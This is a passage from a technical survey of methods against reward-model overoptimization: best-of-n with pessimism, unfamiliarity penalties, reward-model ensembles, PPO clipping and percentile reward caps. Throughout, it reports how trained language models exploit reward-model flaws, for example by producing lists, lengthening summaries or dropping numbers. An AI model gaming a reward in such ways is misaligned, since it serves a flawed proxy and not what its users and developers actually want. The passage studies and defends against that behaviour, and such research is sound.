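A developer could use this table to choose the number of draws, which would be far fewer than the 16 or 64 in common use. The developer can estimate the pairwise error from ordinary answers. With 400 judged pairs and an error near 5%, the standard error is about one percentage point. But the judgements are noisy. Under the standard formula, people prefer an answer that is better by one point only 73% of the time, so single votes would make even a perfect reward model look wrong on many pairs. Above an error of 12.5%, the guarantee disappears at every M. Averaging several votes per pair would help but would cost more.

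The guarantee also weakens when the opponent is not the base model. Many benchmarks compare answers with those of a stronger system such as GPT-4. Sriraman and Block's bounds then contain an extra factor L, the largest density ratio between the opponent and the base model. L may be very large for long answers from two different models, and the developer can rarely calculate it.

### A penalty for unfamiliar answers

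InferenceTimePessimism treats two answers with the same score alike, even if one is ordinary and the other bizarre. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider this too conservative because it holds back good unusual answers along with bad ones. Their method, caution, lowers the scores of individual answers, which makes it closer to the original form of pessimism.

The method of Yu and his coauthors reverses a technique that encourages game-playing agents to explore. In that technique, a small network learns to predict a fixed network's output in situations the agent has already seen. Its predictions are poor in new situations, so the agent receives a reward for prediction error. Yu and his coauthors train a predictor to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers from the base model, which requires prompts but no human labels. They then subtract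 a multiple of the squared prediction error from each candidate's proxy reward and return the candidate with the highest result.

They tested the method with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and the OASST reward model, and sampled up to 512 answers. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K prompts. The table gives the highest accuracy at any n, then the accuracy at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
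|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model (ordinary best-of-n) | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K and raised the peak by about three points. On the two tasks unlike the predictor's training data, ignoring the reward model and returning the most familiar-looking answer worked best. This is good evidence that the reward model was misleading on those tasks, but weaker evidence for combining the two scores, because a developer facing a new task would not know in advance how much weight to give the reward model.

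Some of the gain from the penalty may come from preferring the usual format, which matters a great deal on automatically marked benchmarks and perhaps less elsewhere. In one of the paper's examples, the correct answer to a problem about laundry was 100, but the reward model's top choice among 1,000 candidates was a long step-by-step solution that arrived at 50 and ignored the required format for the final answer. With the penalty, that solution fell to 996th. For another problem, a short, correct and properly formatted solution rose from 976th to first.

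Replacing the reward model's features with those of a random network lowered accuracy at n = 512 from 81.0% to 74.9% at the same penalty weight. Predictors that reproduced the features more accurately did slightly worse at selection because they also predicted the features of unfamiliar answers well, so training the predictor as thoroughly as possible may not give the best penalty.

The accompanying theorem covers a much simpler case, in which the true reward is a linear function of an answer's features. Under further conditions on the reward model, the base model and both networks, the advantage over best-of-n grows at least in proportion to √(ln n). Yu and his coauthors acknowledge that the assumptions are strong. The theorem doesn't show that the penalty is large enough to make the lowered score a true lower confidence bound for a real reward model. In the running example, a command that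 deletes a company's records might look much like the harmless commands in the predictor's training data and receive almost no penalty, although the cap of n still applies.

### What the theory changed, and which constants anyone can know

The theory led people to build alternatives to best-of-n. InferenceTimePessimism came directly from the analysis of coverage, and the caution method is an attempt to apply the same principle less bluntly. The analysis also gives people who keep using best-of-n a reason to stop sampling earlier when the reward model is poor, instead of drawing as many answers as the budget allows.

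The theory does not tell developers where to stop. The best n and the best β both depend on ε and C, which Huang and colleagues acknowledge may be unknown. On mathematics problems with an answer key, a developer can measure both, at least on old problems, since C is one divided by the base model's success rate. But applying the formulas to a new prompt requires the values for that prompt. For open-ended answers, C depends on a target policy that nobody can write down without knowing the true reward. In practice, Huang and colleagues compared settings of β by their results, and the other team did the same for the weight of its penalty. A developer with enough labelled data to do this could also use the data to choose n for ordinary best-of-n. The newer methods would then have the advantage that misjudging the number of draws does less damage.

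Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, object that the unknown C dominates such bounds, so they use a signal that the developer can observe, the distribution of the candidates' scores for each prompt. Their method selects aggressively, much like best-of-n, when few candidates score near the maximum, and moves towards the chi-squared rule when many do, which they call a heavy tail. They report better results than fixed strategies on mathematics, multiple-choice and human-preference tests. However, the developer can't tell from the distribution of scores whether the high scores are right.

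Another extension, *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026), replaces the single score with a model of which answer people prefer in each pair, which allows for circular preferences. Its bound is again an error multiplied by a measure of coverage.

Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, point out that this line of work takes the reward model's accuracy as given. They ask instead when labelled answers are enough for a learner to make good choices, treating every answer as either good or bad. They also show that pessimism can fail completely, using an example in which each prompt has two possible answers. The first is always good, except on one unknown prompt where only the second is certain to be good. On a prompt that the training data don't cover, some reward functions that fit the data accept only the first answer, and others accept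 only the second. A pessimist scores each answer by its lowest reward under any of these functions, so both answers get zero and the pessimist has no basis for choosing between them. A learner who always picked the first answer would be wrong on at most one prompt.

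## Taking the lowest score from several reward models

The pessimist in the last example took the lowest reward over every function that fits the data. A developer can't do that, but can train a few reward models and use the lowest of their scores. This ensemble minimum protects against a bad answer only if at least one of the models doesn't overrate it. Models that share their pretraining and their comparisons often make the same mistakes, so they can all overrate the same answer.

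### Three ways to combine the scores

Suppose k reward models give an answer y the scores r₁(y) to r_k(y). The three scoring rules that Coste and colleagues compared are then

$$\text{mean: } \bar r(y) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i(y) \qquad\quad \text{minimum: } m(y) = \min_i r_i(y)$$

$$\text{variance-penalized: } \bar r(y) - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \big(r_i(y) - \bar r(y)\big)^2$$

The number λ sets how heavily disagreement counts against an answer.

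The minimum is a true lower bound on the reward if, for every answer, at least one model does not overestimate it. Best-of-n with the minimum then has a simple guarantee. Let y* be the best candidate in the batch, ŷ the one with the highest minimum, and r* the true reward. Then

$$r^*(\hat y) \;\ge\; m(\hat y) \;\ge\; m(y^*)$$

The developer therefore loses at most r*(y*) − m(y*), the amount by which the lowest score underrates the best candidate. This limit doesn't depend on how much the other models overrate the bad candidates.

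The condition is hard to meet even if the five models' errors are independent and as often positive as negative. All five would still overestimate one answer in 32 on average, and a batch of 64 would contain at least one such answer 87% of the time. The bound would usually fail by only a small margin.

The condition also needs a common zero point, but each reward model's zero is arbitrary and can change from prompt to prompt. Suppose one model scores answers A and B at 3 and 1, and another scores them at 0 and 1. The minimum favours B. Adding 5 to both of the second model's scores doesn't change its predictions about which answer people prefer, but the minimum now favours A. The mean favours A in both cases. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) added a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each compared pair towards zero, because they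 consider the minimum meaningless without some such step.

### Gains with simulated labels

Coste and colleagues followed the design of the 2022 overoptimization study, using a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human annotators. The gold model labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. In one version of the data, they flipped a quarter of the labels because human annotators disagree about a quarter of the time. Their main ensembles had five reward models of 44 million parameters each.

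In best-of-n, all three rules raised the final gold score above that of the average single model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. These figures are for 12,500 draws, so they may overstate the benefit at 16 or 64. Even with that many draws, the minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization, and the mean showed it only with noisy labels.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. When Coste and colleagues used PPO without a KL penalty, taking the minimum score or penalizing variance reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, they needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered the final gold score considerably. An ensemble may therefore be most useful because it allows a weaker KL penalty.

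With noisy labels, the variance among the five models' scores grew about 2.5-fold during training when PPO optimized the mean, but only about 20% when it optimized the variance-penalized score. This fits the paper's explanation that a policy trained on the mean drifts towards answers that some of the models overrate. Four models did nearly as well as five, but three did noticeably worse.

The noise in this experiment was random, which makes the test easier in one respect. Randomly flipped labels don't give the five models a shared preference for long or confident answers, but human annotators may have such preferences and pass them on to every model.

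### Shared errors with human comparisons

Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons for two of their three tasks and varied how much the reward models had in common. At each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, they pretrained five language models with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times. This gave them "pretrain ensembles", whose members come from different pretraining runs, and "finetune ensembles", whose members share a pretraining run, as in the Coste experiments.

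The reward models performed almost equally well in ordinary testing. On held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries, the largest ones were right 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But two models from different pretraining runs chose different winners in best-of-16 more than half the time.

The table shows how often the selected summary beat an ordinary one when the largest models did the scoring. The ensembles used the mean.

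| Scored by | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One reward model (average) | 85.3% |
| Five models with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five models with different pretraining | 90% |

The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, so it may have shared some of their errors. On summaries, ensembles with different pretraining also had a significant advantage when a separate language model, PaLM 2, was the judge. On assistant dialogues, PaLM 2 rated both kinds of ensemble above single models, with no significant difference between the two.

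Eisenstein and colleagues found that the minimum performed worse overall than the mean, the median and the mean minus one standard deviation. The differences were small, though, and the more cautious rules did slightly better than the mean when smaller models scored the summaries.

Even the pretrain ensembles did not stop reinforcement learning from exploiting some flaws. In the assistant data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After training against the ensemble, about half of the model's answers were lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length. On a third task, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since including fewer details reduces the chance of an error.

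These tests used the mean of the members' scores. Taking the minimum might have held back the lists, because only three of the five members raised the share of lists to about half when used alone. It is unlikely to have helped with the shrinking summaries, because training against any one of the five members produced them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles represent uncertainty well for answers near the boundary between good and bad, but that all the members can extrapolate wrongly in the same direction far from the training data.

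Pretraining five models takes a lot of compute, so much of the later work has looked for ensembles that need less. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, gave one shared network several small output layers. In their initial experiments, this reduced overoptimization as much as a full ensemble did, with less time and memory. The evidence on such designs is mixed. A survey in *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of adapters, small trainable additions throughout a network, worked better than ensembles of output layers. The survey also describes averaging the models' parameters instead of their scores, which leaves only one reward model to run but no disagreement to measure.

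Coste and colleagues left open whether ensembles would help as much if developers kept retraining the reward models on new answers. In the simulations in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), retraining alone reduced overoptimization from round to round, but the improvement levelled off after three rounds and some overoptimization remained.

### How much five scores are worth

Suppose five reward models each score 10% of answers as good when they are bad. If their errors are independent, all five make this error on 0.1⁵ of answers, or one in 100,000. If half of each model's errors instead come from a flaw they all share, the rate is at least 5%, or 5,000 times higher. Adding more models with the same flaw cannot bring it below 5%.

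Language models used as judges show this pattern. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine of them labelled 1,000 items, and all nine were wrong on 51. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent judges:

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

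With J = 9 and ρ = 0.39, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. The nine judges were general language models doing a classification task, so reward models may have a different correlation. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network on the same comparisons have even more in common.

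Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, combined this formula with best-of-n. They split each model's error on an answer into a part c that all the models share and a part u that is its own. If the parts are independent, then

$$\text{Var(error of the mean)} = \text{Var}(c) + \frac{\text{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \text{average disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\text{Var}(u)$$

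Averaging more models reduces only the second part of the error, and disagreement measures only that part. Five models can therefore give similar scores that are all badly wrong, or very different scores whose mean is accurate.

The scores alone can't reveal the error that all the models share. If all five models add a point for a confident tone, their scores look exactly as they would if confident answers really were a point better. A developer needs outside evidence, such as an answer key or fresh human judgements, to tell these two cases apart. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the ensemble minimum as a guarantee, because the guarantee's condition depends on the shared error, which the ensemble can't detect.

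### Searching for the answers that fool every model

Best-of-n makes shared errors more harmful because a single overrated candidate can win if its lowest score beats those of the good candidates. If every reward model overrates the same 1% of the base model's answers, the chance that a batch contains at least one of them is 15% for 16 draws, 47% for 64 and 63% for 100 (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Independent errors can also coincide. At the rate of one in 100,000 from the earlier example, a batch of 12,500 has a 12% chance of containing an answer that all five models overrate.

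Afrin and Shihab bounded how far the models' mean score for the selected answer can exceed its true quality. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, and the models have no constant bias on the prompt, the average excess after K draws is at most √(2v ln K), where v is the variance of the mean score's error. The table applies this bound to 64 draws when each model's error has a standard deviation of 1.

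| Reward models averaged | Independent errors | Errors with correlation 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.88 | 2.88 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 2.08 |
| 20 | 0.64 | 1.89 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.82 |

When the reward models' errors are correlated, most of the available improvement comes from the first five models. This is consistent with the Coste experiments, where the results for four and five models differed little.

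Afrin and Shihab also compared scoring rules on school mathematics problems, using five reward models and 32 candidates per problem. The small model that wrote the candidates produced at least one correct answer for 44 of the 120 test problems. Selecting by the minimum score gave a correct answer on 13 of them, selecting by the mean on 12, and using the best single reward model on 9. With so few problems, none of the rules differed reliably from the mean. Averaged over all possible panels, however, five reward models beat one by 2.8 percentage points.

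They then tried to certify an upper limit on the loss for the same task. The method compares the reward models with two outside measures of quality, here the answer key and another reward model. With 80 pairs of answers, the limit was no lower than the largest possible loss. They estimate that a useful limit would require about 100,000 pairs. A developer with that many answers of known quality might do better to train a new reward model on them.

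In the running example, the base model gives a disastrous answer once in a million samples. If at least one of the five reward models always scores that answer low, best-of-64 with the minimum score almost never returns it. If all five score it above everything else, best-of-64 returns it 64 times in a million, the same rate as with a single reward model. The training comparisons very likely contain no such answer, so all five models have to extrapolate, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensemble members share errors when they do.

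### One formula for the three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derived the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty from a single principle. Treat the k scores as equally likely values of the true reward. An imaginary opponent may then shift probability towards the lower scores, but pays β for each nat of KL divergence from equal weights. The lowest total the opponent can reach, counting the payment, is

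$$\tilde r = -\beta \ln\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_i e^{-r_i/\beta}\right)$$

When β is very large, the penalty for changing the weights keeps the opponent from changing them, and the formula gives the mean. As β approaches zero, the opponent puts all the weight on the lowest score, and the formula gives the minimum. If the possible rewards follow a normal distribution with variance σ², the formula gives exactly the mean minus σ²/(2β), which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β).

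Suppose four models score an answer at 4 and the fifth scores it at 0. The mean is 3.2 and the minimum is 0.

| β | Full formula | Variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.06 | 3.07 |
| 1 | 1.54 | 1.92 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | −9.6 |

As the last row shows, a variance penalty with a large λ can give an answer a reward far below the lowest score from any model. The scores here look nothing like a normal distribution, and the error from assuming one grows as β shrinks. Five scores also give an imprecise estimate of the variance, with a relative error of about 71% even if they come from a normal distribution. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty as the default for small ensembles, because the full formula also depends on finer features of the distribution, such as its skew, which a handful of scores estimates poorly. They set λ from the weight of the KL penalty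 in training instead of tuning it separately.

In this derivation, taking the mean ignores uncertainty, and taking the minimum assumes that the worst score is right. All the rules assume that the spread of scores accurately reflects what the true reward might be. The opponent can only reweight scores that some model gave, so if all five models score a disaster at 4, every version of the formula returns 4.

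The rule also assumes that caution is the right response to uncertainty. A closely related derivation without an opponent gives the same formula with the signs reversed, which raises the reward of uncertain answers. There is no mathematical reason to prefer one version over the other. Hahami and colleagues chose the pessimistic one to prevent reward hacking, and they did not test the resulting rule in experiments.

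### What the ensemble theorems require

Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved a theorem about why ensembles help. They consider n reward models drawn independently from the same training process, and a policy that is optimal for the models' mean score under a KL penalty. As n grows, the policy's true reward approaches that of a policy trained on the average of all the models the process could produce, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If that average equals the true reward, the ensemble removes reward hacking in the limit. If the process is biased, the policy converges to one that is optimal for the biased reward, which is how they explain what Eisenstein and colleagues observed.

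The size of the gap depends on a constant. For scores between −1 and 1, the paper's upper limit on this constant is about 7 when the KL penalty has weight 1, and about 5 billion when the weight is 0.1. The theorem shows why averaging works, but a developer can't use it to decide how many models to train.

It also doesn't apply to the minimum. With independent, normally distributed errors, the minimum is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the true reward for five models and 2.5 below for 100, so adding models makes the estimate more cautious but not more accurate.

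*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem that does concern a minimum. Its method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into separate subsets and trains one policy on each with a cautious version of DPO. It then applies a correction that puts the policies on a common scale, and gives each answer a probability proportional to the lowest value it gets from any policy. For a simple example without the correction, suppose one policy gives answers A and B probabilities of 60% and 40%, and another gives them 10% and 90%. The lowest values are 10% for A and 40% for B, so PEPO would return A 20% of the time and B 80%.

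Barla and colleagues prove that PEPO's regret depends on how well the data cover one good policy, while ordinary DPO needs data that cover every policy. The proof treats prompts and answers as entries in a finite table. It requires enough policies that, with high probability, the lowest estimate is pessimistic for every entry at once:

$$L \ge 3.5\,\ln\frac{|\mathcal X|\,|\mathcal A|^2}{\delta}$$

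Here |𝒳| is the number of prompts, |𝒜| the number of possible answers and δ the allowed chance of failure. For 1,000 prompts with 100 possible answers each and δ = 0.05, this means 67 policies. For answers of 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, it means about 15,000 policies. The amount of data needed also grows with the square of the number of answers, so the theorem guarantees nothing for real text.

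Barla and colleagues used two or three policies in their experiments. Ordinary DPO improved for a few passes through the data and then got much worse, while PEPO levelled off. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, PEPO's answers beat the starting model's 76.1% of the time on a benchmark of general instructions, against 70.7% for a rival method based on the chi-squared penalty. For a Mistral model, the figures were 87.2% and 82.8%. With two of the three base models, using more policies made the results worse because each policy learned from less data.

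Training the policies on separate subsets of the data makes their sampling errors more nearly independent but reduces accuracy. Coste and colleagues instead gave every reward model all of the data, because smaller shares led to worse models. Neither choice removes errors from shared pretraining, since all the PEPO policies are adapters on one base model. The proof also assumes that people's choices follow the true reward through the standard formula, so it doesn't cover a bias shared by all the annotators.

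### Can early caution make later hacking worse?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that making one stage of training more conservative can increase reward hacking in the next. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO at three levels of conservatism, where a higher level keeps the model closer to its starting point. They then trained each version by reinforcement learning against three smaller reward models and tracked its accuracy on school mathematics problems. Their measure of damage adds up the periods in which the proxy reward had risen more from its starting value than accuracy had. It was 31.1 for the least conservative version, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the most conservative.

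They propose that conservative training makes a model's answers less varied, which leaves reinforcement learning fewer ways to improve other than exploiting the reward models' errors. This is plausible, but the experiment gives it little support. It compares three levels of conservatism, and three values fall in a predicted order by chance one time in six. The randomness of the models' output was almost the same at all three levels before reinforcement learning, and afterwards it had risen slightly in the most conservative version. The paper also states that randomness falls as conservatism rises, but the proof in its appendix shows the reverse.

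The measure of damage is also doubtful. For most of the training, accuracy had risen more than the proxy reward, and the measure ignores those periods. In the least conservative version, the difference reached −3 million, probably because the calculation divides by each quantity's starting value plus a tiny constant. If measured accuracy began at zero, a later accuracy of 36% would produce a figure of about that size.

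Sahoo and colleagues also made the penalty in the second stage depend on the level of conservatism in the first, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The reinforcement learning used the mean of the three reward models' scores, so it didn't test whether using the minimum or a variance penalty would have reduced the damage.

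## Clipping and saturating the reward

Clipping needs only one reward model, unlike an ensemble. If a fixed share of the base model's answers to every prompt reaches the cap, clipping turns best-of-n into an approximate quantilizer, and the risk stays limited however many answers the developer draws. Developers usually set the cap at the same reward value for every prompt instead, which gives no such limit. Some of these caps have still reduced overoptimization in experiments, though much of the benefit seems to come from steadier training.

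### PPO also clips something else

PPO, the algorithm behind most of these experiments, has a clipping step of its own. It generates a batch of answers and then updates the model in small steps. For each token, let ρ be its probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model generated the answer. Let A be the advantage, an estimate of how much better the outcome was than the critic expected. PPO maximizes the average of

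$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

With ε = 0.2, the setting Fu and colleagues used, raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage by more than 20% adds nothing further to the objective. The ratio ρ resembles a density ratio, but it compares the model with its own recent version instead of the base model. So a rare token that became 20% more likely in every round would be a million times as likely after 76 rounds.

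Reward clipping changes the score before PPO calculates any advantage, whereas PPO's own clipping limits the probability ratio between the new and old policies. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) found in *Back to Basics* that PPO's clipping took effect less than 5% of the time when they trained language models, and that removing it slightly improved the results.

### Hard caps and smooth ones

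Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived a smooth alternative to a hard cap such as min(r, 5):

$$u = \ln \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here r_ref is the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. The transformed reward u rises almost in a straight line while r is well below r_ref, then levels off towards zero. Wang and colleagues call an answer good if a person would prefer it to the reference. Under the standard formula for comparisons, the probability of this is σ(r − r_ref). They prove that the optimum of training on u with a KL penalty of weight 1 is the base model conditioned on its answer being good.

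Suppose one answer would beat the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. Training on raw scores multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by about ten, while training on the transformed scores with the same penalty multiplies it by 1.01.

Fu and colleagues propose an S-shaped reward called Preference as Reward (PAR). PAR uses σ(r − r_ref) without taking its logarithm, so the reward is the reward model's estimate of how often people would prefer the answer to the reference.

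Neither smooth function changes the order of the answers to a prompt, so neither affects best-of-n with a single reward model. They matter in reinforcement learning and when a developer adds several scores together. Wang and colleagues drew up to 191 answers and ranked them by the sum of a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score. When they transformed both scores before adding them, the top-ranked answer was more often above the base model's median on both.

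### Plain clipping has a mixed record

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) standardized rewards and clipped them to a narrow range. This stabilized PPO, but the KL divergence and other warning signs kept rising. They took this to mean that longer training would still end in collapse.

In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) clipped rewards to between −c and c and compared models at equal answer lengths. Some values of c did better than no clipping, but a cap of 1 could hinder learning by removing the incentive to find better answers. They concluded that clipping needs careful tuning. They preferred to train a reward model with separate outputs for length and quality, and to discard the length output.

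Fu and colleagues compared PAR with seven other methods. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO on about 33,000 prompts, and a language model then compared the trained model's answers with those of the starting model. The table gives length-adjusted win rates after one pass through the data.

| Reward used in training | Win rate | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 899 |
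| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| Standardized by the running mean and standard deviation | 0.0% | 3,183 |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| Log-sigmoid, reference at the 85th percentile | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 |
| Reward model with averaged parameters | 60.7% | 1,073 |
| Reward model with an added training penalty | 0.0% | 1,868 |
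| Quality output of the two-output reward model | 0.0% | 3,672 |

The clipped reward may have failed because its limits follow the running mean, which rises as training raises the scores. A fixed ceiling such as min(r, 5.0) did reduce overoptimization in the same study, as did a stronger KL penalty. Rescaling by the running minimum and maximum also uses moving limits, and its win rate fell during a second pass through the data, while PAR's held up.

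The gap between 0.1% and 70.8% exaggerates the benefit for a developer who stops training in time. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to raise the best win rate a model reaches during training, and that its main advantage is that the stopping point matters less. They suggest stopping when the training reward levels off, since win rates were still high at that point in their runs. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cautions that the true reward may start to fall before the proxy reward stops rising, so a developer would still need an independent check.

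PAR seems to work partly by keeping PPO's critic stable, which has little to do with quantilization or pessimism. Its advantage was smaller with GRPO, which has no critic. Under GRPO, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with raw scores, and only to about 62% with PAR. A Qwen model did slightly better with raw scores, ending at 84% against 81%. With PPO, raw scores made the critic unstable and the Llama model's win rate collapsed.

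### A cap at a fixed fraction gives a quantilizer

Suppose a developer caps the score at the level that the top fraction q of the base model's answers reach. These answers now tie for first place. If the developer runs best-of-n and breaks ties at random, the density ratio of every tied answer is

$$\frac{1-(1-q)^n}{q} \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}$$

This is the earlier formula for ties with F = 1 and F⁻ = 1 − q. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) proved an equivalent formula in order to train a model to imitate best-of-n. Applying it to a cap is a further step. Answers below the cap have lower ratios. As n grows, (1 − q)ⁿ shrinks to zero, so the ratio for the tied answers approaches 1/q, the probability of all other answers approaches zero, and the distribution approaches the q-quantilizer.

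The table gives the number of disasters per million answers for the running example in the worst case, where every disaster scores at or above the cap.

| Draws | No cap | Cap at the top 1% | Cap at the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 15 | 8 |
| 64 | 64 | 47 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 12,500 | 12,400 | 100 | 10 |

A cap at the top 1% therefore keeps the risk at or below 1 in 10,000 for every n. At n = 64, it lowers the average proxy-reward percentile only from 0.985 to 0.984, but it also removes only a quarter of the risk. A cap at the top 10% removes more than four-fifths of the risk and lowers the average percentile to 0.950.

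A counting argument gives the same limit. No later draw can beat an answer that has reached the cap, so the developer can stop there. Stopping early reduces the average number of draws to at most 1/q, so the average number of disasters among them is at most 1/q times the base rate. This is the rewind-and-repeat procedure from the discussion of KL divergence, with a maximum number of attempts.

Returning the first of the tied answers works as well as choosing one of them at random, because the draws are independent. Breaking ties by the unclipped score would restore ordinary best-of-n and remove the protection that clipping provides.

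The developer also needs the right threshold for each prompt. They could draw 1,000 reference answers and set the cap at the tenth-highest score. The true fraction above the cap, q, then varies by chance, so 1/q averages 1,000/9, or about 111, instead of 100. But a developer who has already drawn 1,000 answers could pick one at random from the top ten, which gives a limit of exactly 100. The cap saves computation only if finding the threshold takes less than drawing those answers. Wang and colleagues trained two models to predict the mean and standard deviation of the scores for a prompt, then calculated percentiles by assuming a normal distribution. That assumption is least reliable in the top 1%.

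### Why a fixed number doesn't do the same

Suppose the cap is 5, and the base model's scores on each prompt are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The share of answers that reach the cap depends on the prompt's average score:

| Average score on the prompt | Answers that reach 5 | Limit 1/q |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 84% | 1.2 |
| 3 | 2.3% | 44 |
| 0 | 1 in 3.5 million | 3.5 million |

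The cap prevents nearly all selection on the first prompt and gives no useful protection on the last, where only n limits selection. These differences needn't reflect how hard the prompts are, because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary on each prompt. Wang and colleagues give this as one reason why using the same reference score for every prompt isn't meaningful. When they applied the log-sigmoid without subtracting a reference score for each prompt, training went worse than with raw scores.

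A percentile cap can also shift during training. *Reward Fine-Tuning Two-Step Diffusion Models via Learning Differentiable Latent-Space Surrogate Reward* (2024) describes training image generators with rewards capped at the 90th percentile of recent rewards. The cap steadied training and made tuning easier. But the percentile is calculated from the current model's outputs, so the cap rises as the model improves and sets no lasting limit relative to the base model.

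In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) looked for the level at which a proxy stops being useful. They trained GPT-2 to write dialogue using two automatic scores and found the score levels at which a separate measure, standing in for true quality, began to fall. Holding the average scores at those levels worked better than holding them 10% higher or lower. The best level for each score changed when they considered both together, and finding these levels required repeated access to the separate measure.

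### The much weaker limit under a KL penalty

In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight b, the optimal rule is the exponential weighting described earlier, with λ = b. If rewards lie between 0 and R, then

$$\text{density ratio} = \frac{e^{r/b}}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[e^{r/b}]} \;\le\; e^{R/b}$$

because the denominator is at least 1. For R/b = 10 the limit is about 22,000. Suppose b = 1, ordinary answers score 0 and disasters score 20. Without a cap, the optimal model returns a disaster 99.8% of the time. A cap of 10 reduces this to 2.2%, which is a large improvement but still 220 times the risk under the top 1% cap. PAR's rewards never exceed 1, but Fu and colleagues used a penalty weight of 0.005 in their main comparison. R/b is then 200, and the limit is about 10⁸⁷.

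The limit is so loose because it allows for the case where nearly all ordinary answers have the lowest reward. Rewards based on percentiles exclude that case. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) wanted a denominator they could calculate, so they replace each score with its percentile under the base model, which makes the denominator exactly b(e^(1/b) − 1). They show that estimating the denominator for normally distributed raw scores would take about 10⁴⁰ samples at b = 0.1. Dividing e^(1/b) by their expression gives a highest density ratio of about 1/b, or 10 for b = 0.1.

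The log-sigmoid reward also usefully limits how much more likely any answer can become if the reference score is the 85th percentile, the default that Wang and colleagues recommend. At least 15% of the base model's answers then have at least a 50% probability of being good, so the base model gives a good answer at least 7.5% of the time. Conditioning on the answer being good therefore can't make any answer more than 1/0.075, or about 13, times as likely. This limit follows from Wang and colleagues' result for a penalty of weight 1, and the same reasoning gives a limit of about 6,800 for a weight of 0.1. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* had already described conditioning a generative model as a natural way to build a quantilizer.

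A hard cap at the top fraction q does better still, because it limits the density ratio to 1/q at any penalty weight. The optimal rule gives all the answers tied at the cap the same density ratio, and their total probability, q times that ratio, can't exceed 1. All these limits apply to the exact optimum, which training only approximates. The penalty is also essential, because without it a model that always returned the same disastrous answer would get the same reward as one that spread its answers over the whole top fraction.

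### A cap is not a confidence bound

A cap never raises a score, and neither does a pessimistic estimate such as a lower confidence bound, but only the bound lowers a score according to its uncertainty. Suppose answer A scores 9 with a margin of error of 0.1, and answer B scores 4.9 with a margin of 5. Their lower bounds are 8.9 and −0.1, so a pessimist strongly prefers A. A cap of 5 changes the scores to 5 and 4.9, which nearly removes the difference.

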